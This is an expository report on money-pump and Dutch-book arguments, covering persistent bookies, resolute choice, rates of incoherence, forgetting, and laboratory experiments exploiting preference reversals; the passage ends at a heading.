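According to Rabinowicz, the agent falls into the trap because it believes that its decision on Monday won't affect Friday's offer, and that it will respond to that offer in the same way whatever it has bought. The first belief is true if the bookie is persistent, but the agent could make the second false by following the sure-loss veto. It would then refuse Friday's sale if it had bought both tickets, because the sale would complete a Dutch book, but it could sell if it had bought neither. By Monday's credences, buying the tickets and then refusing the sale is worth 20 cents, so an agent that can rely on its veto should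 buy them.

Rabinowicz considers this kind of escape but thinks it unsafe to rely on, because an earlier choice could just as easily make the agent more willing to take the later bet. The veto avoids that danger if the agent reliably obeys it. But the agent must obey it on Friday, when it may think selling is much better.

### A money pump that survives foresight

Someone who keeps making offers can also exploit an agent whose preferences run in a circle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells an example from 1955 about three academic jobs. A candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because the higher rank carries more prestige. But the candidate also prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because it pays so much more.

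The candidate has been offered the full professorship. The dean charges $20 to replace it with the assistant professorship, another $20 to replace that with the associate professorship, and another $20 to return to the full professorship. The candidate finds each exchange worthwhile and ends up with the original offer and $60 less.

A candidate with foresight can avoid being exploited by this simple scheme if the dean makes no more offers after a refusal. Working backwards, the candidate sees that they would accept the third exchange, so accepting the second would lead them back to the full professorship, $60 poorer. They would therefore refuse the second. Knowing this, they accept only the first and pay $20 for a job they prefer to the original one.

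Rabinowicz's version makes the dean persistent. He comes back three times and repeats any offer that the candidate has refused. The result then depends only on the number of exchanges:

| Exchanges | Final result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Full professorship |
| 1 | Assistant professorship, minus $20 |
| 2 | Associate professorship, minus $40 |
| 3 | Full professorship, minus $60 |

The candidate prefers each result to the one above it, so they will accept whatever the dean offers on his last visit. Refusing on an earlier visit would leave them with one exchange fewer, which they like less. They therefore accept all three offers, knowing what will happen.

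This reasoning requires the candidate to predict every later choice. The agent in Skyrms's example, who doubted its later judgement, didn't need to do this, because it preferred to buy Monday's tickets however it was going to respond on Friday. Critics object that such predictions assume the candidate would still trust their own rationality after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids the objection with a series in which the recommended choice at each step ends the series.

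Gustafsson describes a pump of this kind, which also works with the three jobs. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep the full professorship for $20, with no further offers. If the candidate refuses, he offers the associate professorship. If they refuse that too, they may choose between the full and assistant professorships for free. At that last step, the candidate would choose the assistant professorship, so at the second step they would take the associate one. The first offer therefore amounts to a choice between the associate professorship and the full professorship minus $20. The candidate pays the $20, although they could have kept the same job for free.

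### Did the agent ever have a better option?

Levi, in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, denies that arguments of this kind show anyone to be irrational. When a bookie offers all his bets at once, the agent can refuse the whole set, and would be better off in every case if it did. The agent facing a persistent bookie can't do this on Monday, because it can decide only whether to buy Monday's tickets and must predict what it will do on Friday. Refusing Monday's tickets isn't better in every case either, since it could lead to a loss of $9.90. Levi regards the bookie's profit as a kind of tax on the agent's attitudes.

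Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, replies by changing the example slightly. In his version, the agent could settle all its choices on Monday if it considered them together, but it decides on each offer as it arrives. It therefore has the option of refusing every offer, just as it would if the bookie made them all at once. In both cases, the agent loses because it never considers that option. Levi answered that ignoring an available option is itself irrational, but Rabinowicz disputes this.

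Levi's objection is a good reason not to blame an agent that has no control over its later choices. The agent still loses money, and the objection explains why more information wouldn't help. The agent already remembers its bets and knows what the bookie will do, but it needs some way to influence its choice on Friday.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen proposed that agents use resolute choice, which means adopting a plan for the whole series of offers and carrying it out even when they would otherwise prefer to do something else. Rabinowicz explains that a resolute agent can still abandon the plan but doesn't. McClennen thinks the agent should keep to the plan because it is a reasonable compromise between what its earlier and later selves prefer, and it benefits them all. He does not think that adopting a plan is enough to oblige one's later self to follow it.

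By its Monday credences, the agent that distrusts its Friday judgement expects to gain 20 cents from its best plan, which is to buy both tickets and then refuse to sell on Friday. Without a plan, the best it can expect is a loss of 78 cents. On Monday, it should therefore be willing to pay up to 98 cents for a reliable way to control its later choice.

The further the agent's credence falls, the more self-control this takes. If its credence in A on Friday is 1/2, refusing the sale seems to cost it only the 10-cent reward. At credence 0.3, refusing seems to cost $4.10, and at credence 0 it seems to cost $10.10. An agent that has become certain that A is false must turn down what looks like free money because it planned to on Monday. Drunk or brainwashed people are the sort who need such a plan, but they may well be unable to carry it out.

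Gustafsson distinguishes six ways in which an agent might stick to a plan, and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments:

| How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's main objection |
|---|---|
| It acts against its preferences | This is irrational if those preferences already include everything it cares about |
| It changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it has to change them to avoid exploitation, the original ones seem irrational |
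| It makes itself unable to deviate | This is an extra option that the original problem did not include |
| It has a higher-order preference for being steadfast | Its ordinary preferences should already take this into account |
| It cares about sticking to plans, or about not being exploited, for its own sake | The reasons for the plan may no longer apply, and lost opportunities are sunk costs |
| It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to deviate | This does not help when it does prefer to deviate |

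These objections are strongest against an agent with circular preferences, because those preferences cause the trouble. They are weaker against someone who expects to be drunk. If that person resists the change and keeps their sober opinion, this doesn't suggest that anything was wrong with that opinion.

Making oneself unable to deviate is also sensible where it is possible. Gustafsson objects that it changes the problem, and that the means of doing it may cost more than it saves. Homer's Ulysses had such a means, because his crew could tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Skyrms agrees with Maher that Ulysses did not need to start believing in advance that it would be safe to follow the song. But an agent that cannot bind itself has to rely on its own resolve, and Rabinowicz notes that self-control may not reach far enough into the future.

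### Two refusals that lose a sure $5

An agent can also lose out by refusing bets. In Adam Elga's example, as Rabinowicz presents it, an agent has imprecise credences, which cover a range of numbers. Its credences in heads and in tails each range from 0.2 to 0.8, and it judges each bet by the lowest expected value in the range. A bookie offers it a ticket that costs $10 and pays $25 if the coin lands heads, and then a ticket on tails on the same terms.

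At the bottom of the range, either ticket is worth 0.2 × $25 − $10 = −$5, so an agent that judges them separately refuses both. But the two tickets together cost $20 and always pay $25, so the agent misses a certain gain of $5. Elga concluded from cases like this that credences should be precise.

Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich showed that an agent with foresight can avoid the mistake. It knows that if it buys the ticket on heads, it will also buy the ticket on tails, because the two together guarantee it $5. If it refuses the ticket on heads, it will also refuse the ticket on tails and end up with nothing. The first offer is therefore a choice between a sure $5 and nothing, so the agent buys the ticket. Elga accepted the correction. Rabinowicz adds that the agent would still miss the $5 if the bookie offered both tickets at once and it considered each separately.

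Foresight succeeds here because the agent's credences don't change, so it wants the same thing on both occasions. But the agent also needs memory. If it expects to forget that it owns the first ticket, it can predict that it will refuse the second, so it should refuse the first too. It also needs to know that a second offer is likely. If it knows the chance of a second offer, it will buy the first ticket only if that chance is at least one-half.

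Foresight can make an agent with circular preferences miss a gain. In another of Rabinowicz's examples, the exploiter offers the agent a small reward for each exchange, but each exchange gives it something it likes slightly less. Three exchanges would bring it back to where it started, with three rewards. The agent foresees that it would refuse the third exchange, and therefore the second, so it refuses the first and gets nothing.

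### Remembering what one has turned down

An agent could keep track of the offers it has refused as well as the bets it has accepted. This idea comes up in the debate about incomplete preferences. An agent's preferences are incomplete if there are two options it can't rank and doesn't regard as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives John Broome's example of Abraham, who must choose between obeying God and saving his son's life.

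Gustafsson describes how such preferences can cost an agent money. Suppose the agent has a free trip to Austin and can't rank it against a free trip to Boston. It also can't rank the Boston trip against a trip to Austin that costs $1. It might swap Austin for Boston, then pay $1 to swap back. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has paid for a trip it already had for free.

The blog post *There are no coherence theorems* rejects the argument that theorems about exploitation show that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility. Readers of the post have debated a rule that would prevent the second exchange by forbidding an agent to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The agent turned down the free trip to Austin when it chose Boston, so it may not pay $1 for the Austin trip. It keeps the Boston trip and its dollar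 without having to foresee the second offer.

Gustafsson objects to making choices depend on refused options. In his view, once the free trip to Austin is gone, its loss is a sunk cost that should not affect the choice between the remaining options. Any mistake the agent made was in the first exchange. He therefore argues that the agent should be cautious and refuse that exchange, because it might lead the agent to pay later for something it can now get for free.

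But Gustafsson also shows that someone can exploit a cautious agent. Suppose the agent again has the free trip to Austin, and receives these offers in turn:

1. Keep the Austin trip for $1 and end the series.
2. Keep the Austin trip for $2 and end the series.
3. Take the Boston trip for free and end the series.
4. Choose between the Austin trip for free and the Boston trip for $1.

At the third step, the cautious agent would take Boston, because refusing might lead it to pay for Boston later. At the second step, it can't rank Boston against Austin for $2, so it might choose either. At the first step, it therefore pays $1 to avoid the risk of paying $2.

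An agent that keeps track of its refusals doesn't need to pay. If it has refused to keep Austin for $1, it can't later keep it for $2. If it has refused Boston for free, it can't later pay $1 for it. It can safely refuse the first offer, and it will end up with one of the trips for free. Gustafsson may be right that breaking the rule isn't irrational, but in these examples an agent that wants to keep its money can follow the rule without acting against its preferences, because the rule only excludes options that the agent has no reason to prefer.

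The rule is less useful in the other cases. In Elga's example, the agent prefers having nothing to holding the ticket on heads alone, so it can refuse both tickets without breaking the rule. The sure $5 came from the combination, which the bookie never offered as a single option. The agent that distrusts its Friday judgement has a worse problem. Suppose the bookie would have gone home if the agent had refused his offers on Monday. By buying the tickets, the agent turned down the option of neither gaining nor losing anything. On Friday, if E is true, selling leaves it with a loss of $1, and refusing leaves it with a gamble that it now values at −$1 or less. It likes both of these less than the option it turned down, so the rule forbids everything it can still do.

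## How much incoherence and forgetting can cost

The sure losses in the examples so far have mostly been a dollar or two, but only because the tickets were small. A bookie can make the loss as large as he likes by raising the stakes, so we have to compare the loss with the size of the bets to judge how incoherent an agent is.

### The loss as a share of the bets

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, define an agent's rate of incoherence as the largest sure loss that a bookie can inflict on it, divided by the size of the bets he needs to do so. (They call the incoherent party the bookie, but this report uses the word for the opponent.) They measure the size of a single bet by the most the agent could lose, the most the bookie could lose, or the stake. For a set of bets, they either add up the sizes or take the largest one.

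When they measure the size of the bets, they don't let one bet offset another, because noticing that one ticket wins whenever the other loses is already a step in measuring the incoherence.

Suppose the agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p buys two tickets, one that pays $10 if p is true and one that pays $10 if p is false. If it pays the full $6 it thinks each is worth, it spends $12, gets back $10 and is certain to lose $2.

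| Measure of a bet's size | Size of each bet | Loss divided by the total size | Loss divided by the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the agent can lose | $6 | $2 / $12 = 1/6 | $2 / $6 = 1/3 |
| Most the bookie can lose | $4 | $2 / $8 = 1/4 | $2 / $4 = 1/2 |
| Stake | $10 | $2 / $20 = 1/10 | $2 / $10 = 1/5 |

The first figure is probably the most intuitive. It means that the agent loses a sixth of what it pays. Schervish and colleagues give a general formula. If exactly one of several propositions is true, and the agent's credences in them add up to p, where p is greater than 1, the agent loses (p − 1)/p of what it pays. Here p is 1.2, so the fraction is 0.2/1.2.

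In this example, equal stakes give the bookie the highest rate, and he has no sure profit if one stake is at least one and a half times the other. Adding bets can lower the rate. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 in three propositions, exactly one of which is true. If the bookie sells it a $1 ticket on each, it loses 60 cents on $3 of stakes, or 20%. If he leaves out the first ticket, it loses at least 50 cents on $2, or 25%.

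Different measures of incoherence can rank the same two agents differently. The lottery agent, with credence 0.02 in each of 100 numbers, would pay $2 for a full set of $1 tickets and win back $1. It loses half of what it pays, so by that measure it is more incoherent than the agent that loses a sixth. But its tickets have a total stake of $100, so it loses only 1% of its total stake, while the other agent loses 10%.

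The measures based on possible losses also work badly for propositions that are certain. An agent with credence 0.9 in a tautology will sell a $1 ticket on it for 90 cents. It is sure to lose 10 cents, which is also the most it can lose, so its rate of incoherence is 100%. An agent with credence 0.1 in the tautology has the same rate, although it loses 90 cents. Dividing the sure loss by the $1 stake gives more sensible rates of 10% and 90%.

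This makes the stake a useful measure for bounded agents, which are often unsure of things they could in principle prove. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane propose using rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019). Someone with credence 0.8 in Fermat's last theorem can lose 20% of the stake. If an hour of study raises their credence to 0.9, they can lose only 10%, though they are still incoherent.

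Schervish and colleagues also calculate rates for some standard statistical methods. Suppose a statistician has to decide from a noisy measurement whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and always accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting 0. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the statistician chooses like someone whose prior credence in 0 is about 0.76. If the standard deviation is 2, that credence is about 0.67. The instrument's precision is no reason to change the prior credence, and an opponent who trades on both choices can take up to 8.3% of what the statistician puts at risk.

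### A limit on what changing credences can cost

In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) calculate the largest share of wealth that an agent can be sure to lose to a Dutch strategy. They study statistical and machine-learning models, but the result applies to any agent that trades at its own prices before and after an observation.

How much incoherence and forgetting can cost an agent depends on a number D. For any proposition A about the quantity the agent is predicting, there may be a gap between the agent's present credence in A and the average of the credences it might have in A after the observation, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. D is the largest such gap. It is 0 for a coherent agent that will revise its credences by conditioning.

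The bookie picks the proposition A with the largest gap. Suppose the agent's present credence in A is the higher number. The bookie then makes three trades with a stake of S:

1. Before the observation, he sells the agent a ticket on A at its present price.
2. At the same time, he buys from it a contract that will pay whatever its price for that ticket turns out to be after the observation. The agent sells this for the average later price it expects.
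3. After the observation, he buys a ticket on A from the agent at its new price.

The agent's payment on the contract in step 2 equals what it receives in step 3, and the two tickets on A cancel out. The agent therefore loses the difference between the prices in steps 1 and 2, which is D × S.

The agent's wealth limits the stake. Reason and colleagues require it to have enough cash at all times to pay out on everything it has sold, without counting any tickets it holds. An agent that starts with wealth W must therefore still have S left after losing D × S, so the largest possible stake is W/(1 + D). At that stake, the agent loses

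D/(1 + D)

of its wealth. They prove that no other set of bets on the observation and the predicted quantity can guarantee a larger loss.

The agent that distrusts its Friday judgement thinks there is a 1/5 chance that its credence in A will be 1/4 too low that day. If it expects no other mistakes, D is 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05, and the bookie can take 0.05/1.05, or one twenty-first, of its wealth. This matches the earlier example, where the agent lost $1 on a $20 ticket, because it would have to start with $21 to cover the ticket after losing the dollar. If the same gap appeared before every new observation, the agent would lose more than half its wealth in fifteen rounds.

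D can be zero even if the agent expects to make mistakes. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely, and the agent thinks good news should raise its credence from 0.5 to 0.6 and bad news should lower it to 0.4. It expects to overreact and move to 0.8 or 0.2. The average is still 0.5, so D is 0. A bookie who also sold conditional tickets, as in the Friday example, could exploit this agent, but the theorem does not cover those bets.

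### Is it worth becoming slightly less incoherent?

Few bounded agents can expect to become fully coherent. Julia Staffel argues in her 2019 book *Unsettled Thoughts* that partial progress is still worthwhile, because an incoherent agent can always move towards coherence in a way that makes its credences more accurate and reduces the sure loss it is exposed to.

De Bona and Staffel (2021) explain in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that if no bet has a stake above $1, the largest sure loss in dollars equals the agent's distance from coherence, which is the smallest total change to its credences that would make them coherent. The agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p is 0.2 away, because it could become coherent by lowering both credences by 0.1 or one of them by 0.2. The bookie can therefore take 20 cents per dollar of stake. If the agent lowers just one credence to 0.55, the bookie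 can take only 15 cents.

De Bona and Staffel prefer this measure, which is in the last cell of the table above, to one that divides by the total stake, because the latter captures only the worst part of an agent's incoherence. For example, an agent with credence 0 in a tautology would have a rate of 100% by that second measure, whatever its other credences were.

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, agrees that a Dutch book reveals a practical defect, but denies that the size of the sure loss measures how well credences guide action. His example is Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. Joshua has credence 0.2 in heads but also, incoherently, 0.2 in tails. He has to choose between two options:

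| Option | Heads | Tails | Average at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua uses his credence in heads, he chooses G, which is the better option. By one common measure of distance, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails. As he moves towards them, the amount he can be made to lose for certain shrinks steadily. But once his credence in heads passes 1/3, he switches to F and does worse by 0.8 on average. If he uses his credence in tails instead, he chooses F throughout, because he would choose G only if that credence were above 2/3, and it never is.

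He could instead leave his credence in heads unchanged and raise his credence in tails towards 0.8. Halfway along either route, his possible sure loss is half what it was. But on the second route, his choices between two options that depend on the coin never get worse on average, and some get better, so the size of the sure loss gives him no reason to prefer the better route. Konek adds that credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails are slightly incoherent but still guide such choices better than 0.5 in each.

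He proposes instead to evaluate credences by the decisions they lead to, an idea also found in Levinstein. For each choice between two options that the agent might face, we calculate how far acting on its credence falls short of the best result. We then average these shortfalls, weighting each choice by how likely the agent is to face it. Under mild assumptions, this average is a strictly proper scoring rule, so for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that score better in every case.

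With this change, Konek can recover much of Staffel's conclusion. He shows that some small step towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and decisions, provided the scoring rules for the two are similar enough. But he has proved this only for agents with credences in a single proposition and its negation. He also doesn't fully defend the similarity condition, and two standard rules, the logarithmic and the spherical, fail it when those credences are 0.9 and 0.2.

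Staffel (2022) responded to Konek in *Replies to Fitelson and Konek*. As Konek acknowledges, in her book she evaluates credences and doesn't claim to tell particular people how to change theirs. She suggests moving straight to the nearest coherent credences only when an agent has no information that favours another direction. Joshua knows the chances, so her theory doesn't require him to move to 0.5. This answers the worry about bad advice, but Konek's example still shows that credences with a smaller sure loss are not necessarily a better guide to action.

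Results from machine learning support Konek's point. Reason and colleagues tested eight approximate models on 1,000 simulated problems in which a model had to choose what data to collect next. They compared two formulas for making this choice, which always agree if the model is coherent. For these models, the formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions. A separate measure of incoherence tracked how far the models' rankings of the data were distorted, but it didn't predict how much was lost when the formulas disagreed. That depended on how accurate the model was. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, yet a disagreement led to nearly nine times as much loss for one as for the other. Reason and colleagues therefore treat incoherence only as a warning sign.

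### Learning without becoming more incoherent

An incoherent agent also has to respond to new evidence, but the standard rule, conditioning, assumes that the agent is already coherent. De Bona and Staffel extend conditioning with a rule they call tolerant conditionalization. Under this rule, an agent should plan its responses to evidence so that they don't increase the sure loss it already faces.

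In one example, Jane and Clara both have credence 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. The first two credences imply a credence of 0.8 in B, so a bookie can buy tickets on "A and B" and "B but not A" from either woman, sell her a ticket on B, and make 10 cents per dollar of stake. If they learn that B is true, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A, and Clara plans to have 0.3.

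Jane's plan fits one of the nearest sets of coherent credences, which assigns 0.45 to each of the first two propositions and leaves her other credences unchanged. Her largest sure loss therefore stays at 10 cents. Clara's plan fits none of the nearest sets, and a bookie who can also bet with her after she learns B can take 23 cents from her. Any planned credence between 4/9 and 5/9 would satisfy the rule.

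The usual formula for conditioning can increase an incoherent agent's largest sure loss. Suppose another agent has the same credences, except that its credence in not-B is 0.2. The formula divides its credence in "A and B" by its credence in B, which gives 0.4/0.9, or 4/9. If the agent plans to adopt 4/9 as its credence in A on learning B, its largest sure loss rises from 10 cents to about 14 cents. Planning to adopt 0.5 leaves the loss unchanged.

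An agent that follows the rule will have coherent credences once it has learned the evidence and carried out its plan. But De Bona and Staffel do not offer the rule as a procedure for people to follow. To apply it directly, a bounded agent would have to find the nearest coherent credences, which may be what it couldn't do before. They also allow exceptions. An agent that discovers which mistake made it incoherent should correct that mistake, even if this means changing its credences more than moving to the nearest coherent ones would.

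### What happens when the agent forgets a bet

A vigilant agent can keep its incoherent credences only as long as it remembers its bets. The earlier agent had credence 0.8 in both heads and tails. It started with $2, risked $2 to win $1 on heads, and then refused the mirror bet on tails. Suppose instead that it forgets the first bet before the bookie offers the mirror bet. Neither bet pays out until the toss, so its cash balance is still $2.

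| Portfolio | Heads | Tails | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it thinks it holds | $2 | $2 | 2 |
| What it thinks it would hold after the mirror bet | $0 | $3 | 2.4 |
| What it actually holds | $3 | $0 | 2.4 |
| What it would actually hold after the mirror bet | $1 | $1 | 1 |

The agent applies its rule correctly, but to the wrong portfolio. It accepts the bet because it expects the value of its portfolio to rise from 2 to 2.4, but the bet lowers the value from 2.4 to 1. The agent ends up with $1 instead of the $2 it started with.

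### The expected cost of a lapse

Suppose the agent has accepted every bet in a Dutch book except the last. Let f be the chance that it fails to take its earlier bets into account when the last offer arrives, and let L be the loss from the completed book. If it remembers, it refuses and the book stays incomplete. If it forgets, it loses L. The expected loss from completed books is therefore

f × L + (1 − f) × 0 = f × L

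for each attempt, and n × f × L for n attempts. The lapses don't have to be independent, since expected values add up either way. An agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p that forgets 5% of the time would lose an average of 5 cents per attempt on $10 tickets priced at $5.50, or $50 over 1,000 attempts.

De Bona and Staffel's result limits L. A completed book at the agent's own prices costs the agent at most its distance from coherence times the largest stake. With $10 tickets, this agent loses at most 0.2 × $10 = $2 per completed book, so its expected loss is at most 10 cents per attempt. The agent could halve this limit by forgetting half as often, halving its distance from coherence, or refusing stakes above $5.

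The formula counts only completed books, so it leaves out what the agent loses when it accepts the first bet but remembers it and refuses the second. If the coin in the last example is fair, each bet loses 50 cents on average. The agent therefore loses 50 cents on average even if it remembers the first bet, and forgetting costs it another 50 cents. With a 5% lapse rate, its average loss is 52.5 cents. A perfect memory would save it only 2.5 cents of that, because the rest comes from accepting the first bet.

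The lapse rate may also be higher than it seems. A bookie who keeps repeating the last offer needs the agent to forget only once. If the agent has an independent 5% chance of forgetting each time, the bookie has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 offers. Larger portfolios are also harder to remember. The lottery agent holds 50 tickets when its veto first applies. If it has an independent 1% chance of forgetting each one, there is about a 40% chance that it will forget at least one and buy a 51st. That purchase guarantees a loss of only 2 cents, but the loss could grow because the bookie still has 49 tickets to sell.

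### Forgetting the evidence instead

Forgetting evidence can harm even an agent that is coherent at all times and remembers all its bets, because it changes the agent's credences. Bradley (2024), in *How to lose your memory without losing your money*, discusses an agent that has credence 0.9 that it will be cloudy and pays £9 for a ticket that pays £11 if it is. The agent then forgets its evidence and its credence falls to 0.5, so it is willing to pay £5 for a ticket that pays £10 if it is not cloudy. Together, the two tickets lose the agent £3 if it is cloudy and £4 if it isn't.

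Bradley is puzzled that no industry profits from forgetful people in this way, as insurers profit from people's fear of large losses. His explanation is that forgetful agents are safe from what he calls explicit Dutch strategies. In an explicit Dutch strategy, whenever the agent makes a bet, it knows the stakes and odds of all the other bets and knows that the bets form a Dutch strategy.

Suppose someone tells the forgetful agent that the second ticket would complete such a strategy. It can work out that it earlier bet on clouds, and so must have been more confident of clouds then. If it knows that its credence fell because it forgot something, it should defer to its better-informed earlier self. It then raises its credence, though perhaps not all the way back to 0.9, and no longer wants the second ticket.

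Agents that learn are safe for the same reason, except that the earlier self defers to the later one. An agent is in danger when neither self defers to the other, for example after a religious conversion, when each thinks the other's judgement is worse. Knowing about all the bets doesn't help such an agent, just as it didn't help the one that distrusted its Friday judgement.

Bradley's argument shows how a record of bets can partly replace forgotten evidence. Suppose the woman who ate spaghetti last night now has credence 0.99 that she did, and expects to have credence 0.1 a year from now. A bookie could sell her a $1 ticket on spaghetti for 99 cents today and buy one back for 10 cents next year, which would cost her 89 cents whatever she ate. If she finds the receipt for the first ticket, she can infer that she used to be almost certain, and refuse to sell.

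Without the receipt, she could lose up to 47% of her wealth to the bookie, since D is 0.89 in her case. That limit depends on the rule that she must cover every sale in cash. If she could cover the sale with the ticket she already holds, she could spend her last 99 cents on the ticket and be left with 10 cents, a loss of about 90%.

The argument does not help an agent that has forgotten its bets. It faces no explicit Dutch strategy, since it doesn't know all the other bets, but it still loses money. The agent with credence 0.8 in both heads and tails never changed its credences, so it has no better-informed earlier opinion to defer to and needs instead to know which bets it has bought.

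### Does a bookie with a good memory know too much?

Bradley also explains the safety of forgetful agents in terms of what the bookie knows. A bookie who knows no more than the agent will also have forgotten whether the agent's credence in clouds used to be high or low, so he can't tell whether to offer a bet on clouds or against them. But real bookies keep records, which raises the question of whether a bookie who remembers the agent's forgotten bets has an unfair advantage.

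Taken literally, the rule that the bookie may know no more than the agent about anything excludes this bookie. On Friday, he knows that the agent owns a ticket on p, but the agent does not know this. His profit would then not count as the result of a Dutch strategy, or as evidence that the agent was unreasonable.

A bookie who knows only which bets an agent holds can't make a sure profit from the agent if its credences are coherent and don't change, whereas inside information about the outcome can be used against any agent.

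The bookie may not need to remember the bets. The agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p finds either ticket attractive at $5.50 on any day. On Monday morning, before the agent has forgotten anything, the bookie could write down a plan to offer one ticket that day and the other on Friday. He could then forget the plan's purpose and still follow it. His profit comes from a fault that the agent's credences had from the start, and the agent's forgetting only removes its protection. It therefore seems reasonable to count this as a Dutch strategy, even if the bookie keeps a ledger.

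The ledger matters more when the agent has forgotten evidence. If the bookie's records show that the agent once paid £9 to bet on clouds, he can tell which way its credence has moved and which bet to offer. The agent has lost that information, so the bookie is profiting from something only he still knows. He doesn't need this advantage when both of them can foresee the forgetting. The woman who ate spaghetti and the bookie both know today that her credence will fall, so he can plan next year's purchase now without knowing anything she doesn't. She can protect herself by keeping the receipt or writing down what she had for dinner.

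## Whether incoherence is exploited in practice

The losses calculated so far depend on a bookie who finds an agent's inconsistencies and trades on them. Experimenters have acted as the bookie in the laboratory, trading with people who had inconsistent preferences rather than incoherent credences. Economists have also estimated how much a bookie could take from ordinary shoppers, and asked whether competition would leave him any profit.

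### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

The laboratory work exploits a pattern called preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated in 1971. *Preference Reversal*, a review by Braga (2003), gives a typical pair of bets. The safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each bet is worth about $3.85 on average.

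Many people choose to play a safe bet over a long shot but set a higher minimum selling price on the long shot. When Lichtenstein and Slovic let people play for real money, 32% of responses followed this pattern and 5% followed the opposite one. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it.

These inconsistencies concern preferences. The chances in each bet are stated, so someone can price one bet higher yet prefer the other without having incoherent credences. A bookie can still profit by selling them the bet they price higher and then letting them swap it for the one they prefer.

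### Trading against people who reverse

In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) exploited incoherence with real money. Participants chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets, then repeated both tasks in a second run. One group knew beforehand that the experimenter might make any trades that fitted their answers, but not which trades he had in mind.

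After the first run, the experimenter carried out one round of trades on every pair of bets where a participant had preferred one but priced the other higher. In Braga's illustration, a participant prefers the safe bet but prices it at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter sells the participant the long shot for $5, exchanges it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $3. The participant has then lost $2 of an initial $7 and holds no bet.

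| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Trades | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

A participant loses the price gap in each round of trades. Multiplying the gap by the number of reversals gives a rough loss of $7.90 per person in the first run and $2.80 in the second, a fall of 64%. In the other group, the amount the experimenter could have taken fell by 37% with practice alone. People therefore seem to have learned something from losing money that they did not learn from practice, although the groups already differed in the first run, before any trades.

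The warning that trades were possible had no clear effect in that first run. The warned group reversed more often, but by smaller amounts. Braga suggests that some of them may have priced the long shots low for fear of having to buy them, which would have produced small reversals in the opposite direction. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

One round of losses did not stop people from reversing, since they still reversed on 1.6 of the six pairs afterwards. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) showed 83 people three pairs of bets, one pair at a time, and told them they would have to make any trades that fitted their answers. If someone reversed, Chu and Chu took their money and asked about the same pair again, until the prices agreed with the choice. People who reversed on the first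 pair needed 1.7 rounds on average to stop.

| Participants | Reversed on pair 1 | Reversed on pair 2 | Reversed on pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not yet lost money | 29 of 83 | 11 of 54 | 6 of 43 |
| Had already lost money | – | 5 of 29 | 1 of 40 |

On the second pair, people who had lost money reversed almost as often as people who had not (17% against 20%). But everyone who had lost money had just reversed, so that group had probably improved. By the third pair, its rate had fallen to 2.5%, against 14% for the others.

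The experiment made the lesson easy to learn, because the loss followed within minutes and participants were immediately asked the same question again. They also had no chance of playing any of the bets, so it didn't matter to them which they really preferred, and they only had to make their answers match.

### Consistent or only wary?

Someone who makes their prices match their choices may only be checking each price against the choice they just made, which is a kind of vigilance. If they had become consistent, their prices and choices would agree even where nobody could exploit a mismatch.

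*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes two follow-up experiments. In the first, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that people who had lost money in this way also showed fewer preference reversals on hypothetical bets, which no one could trade on. Some of these bets had experiences as prizes, such as seeing a grizzly bear. The participants had therefore learned more than how to avoid an immediate loss. They reduced their reversals mainly by lowering their price for the long shot.

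This was probably the right correction. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman looked at 620 reversals in which a fixed sum lay between the prices a person had put on the two bets. They also asked the person to choose between that sum and each bet. In 66% of cases, the person preferred the sum to either bet, even though they had priced the long shot above it. In another 18%, they had overpriced the long shot and underpriced the safe bet. Only 10% involved circular choices. Most of the payoffs were imaginary, but a group with a chance of real payment gave similar results.

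The second follow-up, by Cherry and Shogren, suggests that people learn to be wary. People who had learned about money pumps also tended to lower their prices for other low-probability bets, which were not part of any pair. Someone who lowers their price for every long shot will sometimes lower a price that was already correct. Cherry and Shogren got the same effects by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples, so people can learn the lesson, good or bad, without losing any money.

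### Reversals that nobody exploits

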